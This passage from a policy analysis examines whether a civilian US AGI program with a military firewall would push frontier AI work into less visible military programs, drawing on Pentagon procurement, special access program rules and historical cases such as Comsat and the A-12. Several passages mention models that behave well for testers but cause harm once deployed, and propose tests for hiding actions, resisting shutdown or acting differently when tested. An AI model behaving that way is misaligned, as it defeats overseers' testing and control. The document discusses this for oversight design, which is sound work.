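The office now publishes less about itself, even though there is no civilian firewall. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names two leaders and no longer lists the other senior posts. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was in charge of Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told her that this "isn't a minor detail", because Congress, suppliers and troops need to know who is accountable. An anonymous source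 said that several senior posts were vacant, which may explain some of the missing information.

The Pentagon already uses AI on a very large scale. Its GenAI.mil platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the platform, which already offered Google's Gemini.

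Congress has also told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. The 2026 defense authorization law, whose text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required a steering committee by April 2026. The committee must write policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and assess whether rivals are pursuing it. It must also work out how people could override such systems, but Congress did not tell it to build AGI.

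The committee's named members are all senior Pentagon officials, so it does not count as oversight in the sense used here. But it must send a report to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Congress will then have some idea of the military's plans for AGI before it decides whether to create a civilian program.

### Whether a firewall would create a military program

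If Congress founded a civilian AGI program now, most military AI work could not count as displaced, because that work is already under way. As with NASA, the firewall would largely confirm an existing division of labour.

Genesis would be harder to divide. To make it the civilian program, Congress would have to remove the weapons challenges. Nearly all of that work would probably continue at the NNSA, which has its own supercomputers. The displacement rate would be high, but the harm might be small, because the energy secretary and Congress would still oversee the work and the weapons laboratories would have classified most of it anyway. Congress would also have to choose between barring weapons work and barring the weapons laboratories. If it barred the laboratories, the mission would lose their fusion and nuclear fuel projects too.

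The Pentagon is not publicly known to train its own frontier model, and it has had little need to because several companies sell it theirs. A civilian state program could cut off that supply by absorbing those companies or taking the chips they depend on, and the firewall would prevent the state program from replacing them as a supplier. A civilian program that left the companies in business would put much less pressure on the Pentagon to start its own program.

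### What a copy can replace

Copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original owner with a working model, whereas each additional satellite for the intelligence agencies or bomb for the armed forces had to be built. Training the copy further on new data can change what it knows or how it behaves. The armed forces might therefore need only a copy of the civilian model, chips to run it and a fairly small team, rather than a second program.

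A firewall can easily fail to cover transfers of model weights. If a charter bars the civilian program's staff from weapons work but allows the program to hand over its weights, their model may still end up in weapons. The charter would have to restrict these transfers as well as the work itself.

Copies also go out of date. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the leading model changes every month or even every week, as Vincent reported. A military that relied on copies would keep asking for new ones, and each request would give the civilian program a chance to refuse or set conditions. The Atomic Energy Commission had less leverage over the military, because a bomb stayed useful for years after delivery.

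### Three routes to a military model

The armed forces could get a frontier model by training their own, retraining a copy of someone else's, or buying access from a company.

| Route | Main costs | What outsiders could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run, and billions for research and a data center | A large site, its power supply and chip orders | Needs scarce researchers and chips |
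| Retrained copy | Probably a small fraction of the original run, plus secure computing and cleared staff | Very little | Needs the weights, and newer versions later |
| Purchase | Contracts worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Suppliers' names and some prices, but few terms | Depends on suppliers and their terms |

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure covers only the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, about $500 million of it for final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. A second program could save much of that if it already knew which methods worked.

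Retraining a model costs less than the original training because the model has already learned most of what it needs. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of data. Suppose the original run cost $500 million and used 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training the model on another 100 billion tokens of classified reports, one three-hundredth as much data, would cost about $1.7 million. These figures are illustrative, and failed attempts, secure buildings and staff with security clearances could multiply the cost many times. But even a hundredfold increase would leave it well below the cost of the original run.

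The Pentagon was already discussing this route in 2026. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review* that the Pentagon planned to set up secure data centers where companies would train separate military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could use classified documents to answer questions but were not trained on them. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would first test the method on unclassified data. It would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see any of it.

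Retraining of this kind would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the model, which might then reveal them to users not cleared to see them. The Pentagon would therefore have to treat the new weights as secret. That would make the copy hard to inspect from outside, because the civilian program could not take it back for testing. Earlier safety tests might not apply to the copy, since retraining can change how a model behaves.

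The Pentagon now gets AI mainly by buying access to companies' models, and its users do not always get the best a company can offer. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. These limits come from government systems rather than a firewall, but they give the Pentagon a reason to want its own models.

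### How secret a second training program could be

Forethought's draft treaty sets a threshold of 10^27 operations for a training run. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training gets 40 percent of that speed, 250,000 H100-equivalents do 10^20 operations a second and finish a run of that size in 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 0.3 gigawatts, when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* described it. A typical AI data center costs about $29 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI (2025).

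| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of the site | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 megawatts | $1.7 billion | 19 months |
| 250,000 | 300 megawatts | $8.7 billion | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 megawatts | $35 billion | 1 month |

The smallest site would be the easiest to hide. It would use about as much power as 50,000 American homes, and in satellite pictures it might look like an ordinary commercial data center. The money could also be hard to trace, since the NRO once built up nearly $4 billion in unspent funds without Congress noticing. But the training run would take 19 months. At the recent rate of growth, the largest data center would become more than six times as powerful in that time, and the secret model could be well behind when it was finished.

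A program that had to discover its own methods would take much longer. If its final run used only a tenth of its computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the smallest site would need almost 16 years and the middle one more than three. A full second program that kept up with the frontier would probably need a site that outsiders would notice, but one that copied known methods and accepted an older model could be much smaller.

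A government could hide classified AI work at a visible site by renting part of a commercial data center or using a building the public already knows about. Satellite images would show the building and perhaps its cooling equipment, but not what model was being trained inside.

### The case that AI makes displacement worse

Researchers who can test and correct advanced AI are scarce, and a second program would compete for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 reviewers and each has a 2 percent chance of finding a given flaw. If they all work independently on one model, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. If they are split evenly between two programs, the chance falls to 64 percent in each. Real reviewers often miss the same flaws, so splitting them may reduce the chance by less than this.

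Secrecy also makes the division uneven, because military reviewers could read what the civilian side published, but civilian reviewers could not read classified findings. If both programs used versions of the same model, a flaw in the original would probably be in both. Military reviewers would have an 87 percent chance of learning of the flaw, while civilian reviewers' chance would stay at 64 percent. The civilian program might go on using a model that military staff already knew was dangerous. Only the 50 military reviewers could look for flaws that came from military retraining.

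These faults could also do more damage than those of earlier secret programs. When a Corona satellite failed, the government lost a rocket and some film. A misaligned model might behave well for a few cleared testers and cause harm only after the military connects it to its networks. The NNSA's interest in self-improving models adds to this concern, because earlier safety test results can stop being valid once a model changes itself. Kokotajlo's argument that secrecy leaves too few people to judge such systems therefore applies especially to a displaced program.

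A secret program could also alarm rivals. American satellites helped end fears of a missile gap because analysts could count Soviet missiles, but analysts can't judge an AI model's capabilities that way. A Chinese analyst who saw a large American data center with no known customer might assume it was training a military AGI and recommend that China speed up its own program. The civilian program's peaceful charter would do little to reassure the analyst, because the data center could hold a copy of the civilian model's weights.

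However, some of these harms might occur even without a firewall. The Pentagon began planning to retrain models on classified data while it was buying from companies and had no civilian state program to work around. A joint program might also classify its military reviewers' work, so the civilian side would still not see their findings.

### Finding the computing power, or denying it

The best reply to the displacement argument is that frontier AI depends on large, expensive sites that a government can find and control. Thirteen American data centers held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, which tracks them through satellite images and public permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one way to verify future AI agreements, because permits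 and company statements are not enough. In the 1960s most members of Congress had no independent way to learn about spy satellites, but today a private research group can publish pictures of a new data center.

Congress could go further and block a second program by refusing to fund a large military training site, or by requiring approval for large training runs anywhere. Such a program would need many chips before it produced anything, so overseers would have time to act. The Atomic Energy Commission's ownership of all fissionable material gave it a similar advantage over the Air Force in 1952.

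AI computing is harder to monopolise than plutonium. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A control that covered only the leading laboratories would therefore probably miss most of the world's AI chips, and a determined agency could rent chips in many other places. Some new data centres also have their own gas plants, so public grid records would not show all their power use.

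An agency that had a model's weights could retrain them on far fewer chips than the original training took, so overseers looking for giant data centers would miss it. To catch retraining, they would have to control the weights and know who held every copy. Congress has started to protect weights from foreign rivals. Lawfare reports that the 2026 defense law requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a civilian program that relied on it for security would also need rules to stop it from taking a copy for military use.

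## Overseeing a separate military program

A defender of a firewall can accept that military work will continue elsewhere and still reject the displacement argument, because Congress can require a separate program to be publicly known and open to inspection. In the illustrative model, such a requirement would raise *q*, the chance that outsiders catch a fault in the military program. If 80 percent of the barred work moves and *p* is 0.6, the firewall leaves fewer faults uncaught once *q* exceeds 0.5. If all the work moves, *q* has to exceed 0.6. The earlier example assumed a *q* of only 0.3, so oversight would have to improve a great deal.

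### The defense satellites that Comsat did not build

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 led to the creation of Comsat, a private company meant to build a global civilian satellite network with other countries. Congress did not bar Comsat from serving the armed forces. According to LaVean's *An Analysis of the Feasibility of Increased Dependence on Commercial Communications Satellites* (1975), the Act directed the president to use the commercial network for general government purposes, but allowed a separate one for "unique governmental needs" or where the national interest required it. Senators added the second exception in case Comsat charged too much or served the public badly.

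The military had been planning its own satellites since 1958. After an overambitious Army project, Advent, ended in 1962, the Air Force designed a simpler system. In October 1963 Defense Secretary McNamara put it on hold and wrote to Joseph Charyk, the NRO's first director, who by then ran Comsat. McNamara asked whether Comsat could meet the military's special needs for substantially less. He expected the Pentagon's own system to cost $165 million to set up and $111 million to maintain for five years. A House committee later estimated that Comsat would have billed the Pentagon at least $35 million a year, or $175 million over five years.

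The plan failed partly because the military wanted features that commercial customers did not need, such as resistance to jamming, mobile ground stations and control independent of foreign companies. The Space Review's *When second best is good enough* attributes the failure to these requirements, especially secure communications. But officials disagreed about how serious the technical problem was, and in June 1964 Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance still maintained that the shared design met every important requirement.

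The political problem was harder to solve. The State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of official papers, records that European governments discussed the shared system in March 1964 and thought it a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a network that reserved half its capacity for the American military. General James O'Connell, the president's telecommunications adviser, warned that promoting a peaceful global system on those terms would look hypocritical. Congressman Chet Holifield, whose subcommittee was investigating, objected to the delay, telling President Johnson that the Pentagon would not know until October 1965 whether Comsat could meet its needs.

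The Pentagon gave up that summer, and Johnson confirmed the decision to the press on 8 August. The same month, the United States and its partners signed the agreements that founded Intelsat to own the civilian network. A RAND study had predicted in 1963 that other countries would join more readily if the military had its own system. The timing fits that prediction, but the Europeans also had little choice. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they had considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology.

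Congress could follow the separate program in detail. Holifield's subcommittee held 18 days of hearings between March and August 1964. The House Committee on Government Operations published the record as *Satellite communications, 1964* (1964), which runs to 793 pages. The trade press reported on the satellites' design and the Air Force's briefing for bidders. In its report, the committee discussed the program's costs, orbits and rockets, and strongly criticised McNamara for wasting time on the talks.

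But the Pentagon rejected the committee's advice to use the reliable Atlas-Agena rocket and, to save money, launched the satellites on test flights of the new Titan III-C. A launch failure in August 1966 destroyed eight satellites, a risk the committee had feared, but by June 1968 the Air Force had put 26 into orbit. *The Space Review* puts the cost of the revised plan at $33 million, a fifth of the original estimate. The committee had enough information to argue with the Pentagon about a real risk, though the Pentagon may still have been right to choose the Titan.

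Some uses of the satellites stayed secret. During the Vietnam War, a project called Compass Link used them to send reconnaissance photographs from Saigon to Washington, and little is known about it. A publicly declared military AI program could also hide its most sensitive uses.

### The military clauses of Intelsat

Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, let Intelsat provide "specialized" services on request, but not for military purposes. According to the text published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, the agreement did not apply to separate satellites used "solely for national security purposes". Members could therefore build military networks without asking Intelsat.

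The bar applied to certain services, whoever the customer was. The treaty text at e-archiv.li, a Liechtenstein archive, includes leased telephone and data circuits among ordinary public services, so armed forces could rent them like anyone else. By 1975 the Pentagon was leasing nearly 200 long-distance satellite links from commercial companies, and LaVean thought a well-managed move to satellites could save more than $100 million a year compared with the existing ground network.

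A civilian AI program could draw a similar line by selling the armed forces the same access as other customers but refusing to build them a special version. That might keep logistics and office work under the civilian program's safety checks. It would work only if the Pentagon accepted the offer, and Anthropic's refusal to support two uses led the Pentagon in 2026 to move away work that the company was willing to do.

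The satellite split was not displacement, since the military program was older than Comsat and no law barred Comsat from the work, but it shows that the third and fourth premises can fail even when there are two programs. However, communications satellites were easier to discuss in public than spy satellites because the Pentagon had less to hide about how they worked. A military AI program would be harder to discuss than communications satellites but easier than spy satellites.

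### What Congress sees of secret programs

Congress has much better access to secret programs than it had in the 1960s. After investigations in 1975 exposed assassination plots and spying on Americans, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Since 1980 the law has required intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress had earlier used for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Defense Department, however, reports its secret weapons programs mainly to the armed services and appropriations committees. If the NSA trained a model and the Air Force used it, each group of committees might see only part of the program.

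The main law on secret military programs is section 119 of Title 10, *Special access programs*. It requires the defense secretary to report on these programs to the defense committees by 1 March each year, giving the total amount requested and, for each program, a short description, its main milestones and its costs so far. The Pentagon must also notify the committees 30 days before it starts a new special access program. The National Nuclear Security Administration has to file a similar report under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, so the reporting rule would cover any special access work in the Genesis Mission's weapons projects.

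The defense secretary can waive part of the report if including it would harm national security. The secretary then gives the missing information only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Officials call programs reported this way "waived" programs.

| Type of military program | Is its existence public? | Who in Congress gets details |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | All members, through budgets and hearings |
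| Acknowledged special access | Yes | Defense committees |
| Unacknowledged special access | No | Defense committees |
| Waived special access | No | At most a dozen committee leaders |

A dozen people may be too few to judge a technical program, especially without their staff. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House told only a few congressional leaders about a program to intercept Americans' communications without warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He felt unable to evaluate the program because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. A senator hearing about a military AI model under waived rules would be in the same position, and would probably find the subject harder.

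Congress has tried to protect its existing access to classified programs. *Title 10, §119a* of the U.S. Code bars the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs that the committees could see when the 2022 defense law passed, or that later come under the committees' jurisdiction. It also requires a yearly report on programs that restrict access through a system other than the special access rules.

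Auditors have less power than the committees. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, can review special access programs if its staff get the necessary clearances, but it cannot sue to obtain records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. Auditors could therefore probably examine a secret AI program's spending on chips more easily than an intelligence agency's use of the model.

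### The A-12

The Navy's A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, was a special access program. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop it and build the first eight aircraft for no more than about $4.8 billion. The law requiring yearly reports to Congress on such programs dates from December 1987, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* (1995), so Congress was entitled to reports for the whole life of the contract.

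| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1988 | Navy signs the development contract |
| 26 April 1990 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney defends the program to Congress |
| 1 June 1990 | Companies tell the Navy they will exceed the price limit and deliver late |
| November 1990 | Navy inquiry reports on what went wrong |
| 7 January 1991 | Cheney cancels the A-12 |

The companies made their admission only 36 days after Cheney testified. The Navy inquiry, led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, found that cost data pointing to a large overrun had existed before the testimony. Program managers had favored optimistic forecasts, and the warnings did not reach Cheney. The law required the Pentagon to report to Congress, but its reports could only be as accurate as the information its leaders received.

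By the time Cheney canceled the contract, the government had paid about $2.7 billion, more than half the price limit, and had received no aircraft. It had spent an average of $75 million a month over 36 months. At that rate, canceling in late April 1990 instead of January 1991 would have saved more than $600 million, before any costs of closing the program. The companies settled in 2014 by giving the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million, which left the government with a net cost of about $2.3 billion.

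Secrecy was only part of the cause, since public weapons programs also run late and over budget. But it limited how many people could question the forecasts, and it later kept the courts from settling who was to blame. The companies said they had failed partly because the government did not share what it had learned about stealth from earlier secret aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not decide this claim without exposing state secrets, and left each side with the money it already had.

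If the companies' complaint was justified, the A-12 program suffered because secrecy kept it from learning from other programs. A military AI team might repeat a mistake that another cleared team had already found. Cost overruns and missed deadlines at least revealed the A-12's faults, but they might not reveal a model that behaves well in tests and dangerously in use.

### Military AI oversight in 2025 and 2026

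The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before the military uses them, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. The 2024 defense law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, and the 2025 law requires yearly reports on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

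The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It does not cover software that recommends targets to a person, which is what the military uses Maven to do. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, warn that operators who are supposed to check these recommendations may become too willing to accept them. The human review would then catch few errors.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has fewer people to find faults. Congress created an independent weapons testing office in 1983 so that the services would not be the only judges of their own equipment. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon said the office duplicated other testing and that the cut would save $300 million a year. But an independent tester has to duplicate some of the services' testing to check it, and the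 cut came as the Pentagon was buying AI faster.

Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon also sharply reduced its work on preventing civilian harm. Congress had written a center for this work into law in 2022, so a defense secretary cannot lawfully abolish it, but can leave it with very few staff. A firewall may likewise not protect much if the law behind it creates an oversight office but sets no minimum staff or budget.

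The Pentagon also keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to check how well many of its systems work, because companies own them. A civilian firewall didn't cause this secrecy, but the secrecy suggests that *q* is low today and that Congress would have to act to raise it.

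### Rules to pair with a firewall

Congress could start by requiring the Pentagon to publicly declare any program that trains or retrains a frontier model, though the program's methods could stay secret. The 1964 defense satellites are a good precedent, and the rule would prevent a repeat of the NRO, whose existence was long hidden. The main risk is that a declaration might encourage rivals to speed up their own programs. That risk is probably small for a large training site, which rivals could see from space anyway, but larger for a retrained copy, which they might never have noticed. The rule would fail if officials declared one program and hid another, so Congress would also have to bar this work from the waived category.

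The government could also require both programs to pass a common set of safety tests. The Navy's nuclear reactors are a partial precedent. They do not need civilian licenses, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, has reviewed new naval designs, using staff with security clearances and an expert committee. The tests for a military model could not be identical to those for a public chatbot, because the military model may have to help with a cyberattack that a civilian one should refuse. But tests for both programs could check whether a model hides its actions from its operators, resists being switched off or behaves differently when it detects a test.

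Shared tests would delay military releases and require more testers with security clearances, who are scarce. They could also give both programs the same blind spot. The Navy does not have to follow the civilian regulator's advice, and a military AI program with the same freedom could ignore a failed test when rushed. A stronger rule would forbid using a system that failed unless the defense secretary signed a waiver and sent it to Congress.

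Cleared inspectors with access to both programs would do more than tests alone, because they could look for faults that nobody had thought to test for. The closest model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to review safety at the nuclear weapons plants. Its staff have clearances, and some work permanently at the sites. The board publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary must answer them publicly. It costs about $40 million a year, less than a tenth as much as the $500 million training run in the earlier example.

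Such inspectors could also tell the civilian side about flaws that military reviewers find in a shared model. In the earlier example with 100 reviewers, that would raise the civilian side's chance of learning about a flaw from 64 to 87 percent. The law would have to give inspectors an explicit right to pass on these findings, which might otherwise stay classified.

The safety board's history suggests how inspection could fail. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and sites, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights the following year. The board also has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves. AI inspectors with a similar limit might check a data center's physical security but not the model itself.

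A log of weight transfers would record every copy that left the civilian program, who received it and what they were allowed to do with it. The United States already keeps a similar record for nuclear material, a national database to which both the sender and the receiver report each transfer. The direct cost of an AI log would be low, though the log would be a valuable target for spies. But this kind of accounting works better for nuclear material than for weights. In 1965 inspectors found that a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, had less highly enriched uranium than its records showed, with more than 90 kilograms unaccounted for. If someone secretly copied a set of weights, a count would show nothing missing. The log would therefore need technical backing, such as encrypted weights that run only on registered chips.

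Congress could also require yearly totals for military spending on frontier AI, with a figure for the public and a breakdown for the committees. It already gets such totals for special access programs, and since 2007 the government has published the total national intelligence budget. Publishing one more total would reveal little to an enemy. Agreeing on what to count would be harder. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomous systems in 2026 includes much that is not AI and leaves out AI used elsewhere. Officials could also pay for a secret program with unspent money, as the NRO's surplus showed, or hide it in a general cloud computing contract.

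Even accurate budget totals would not reveal a small program. Retraining a copy might cost $1.7 million in computing, as in the earlier example, which is too little to notice in a $1 trillion defense budget. Congress would need the log and the inspectors to find work on that scale. Budget totals would be more useful for detecting a second full training program.
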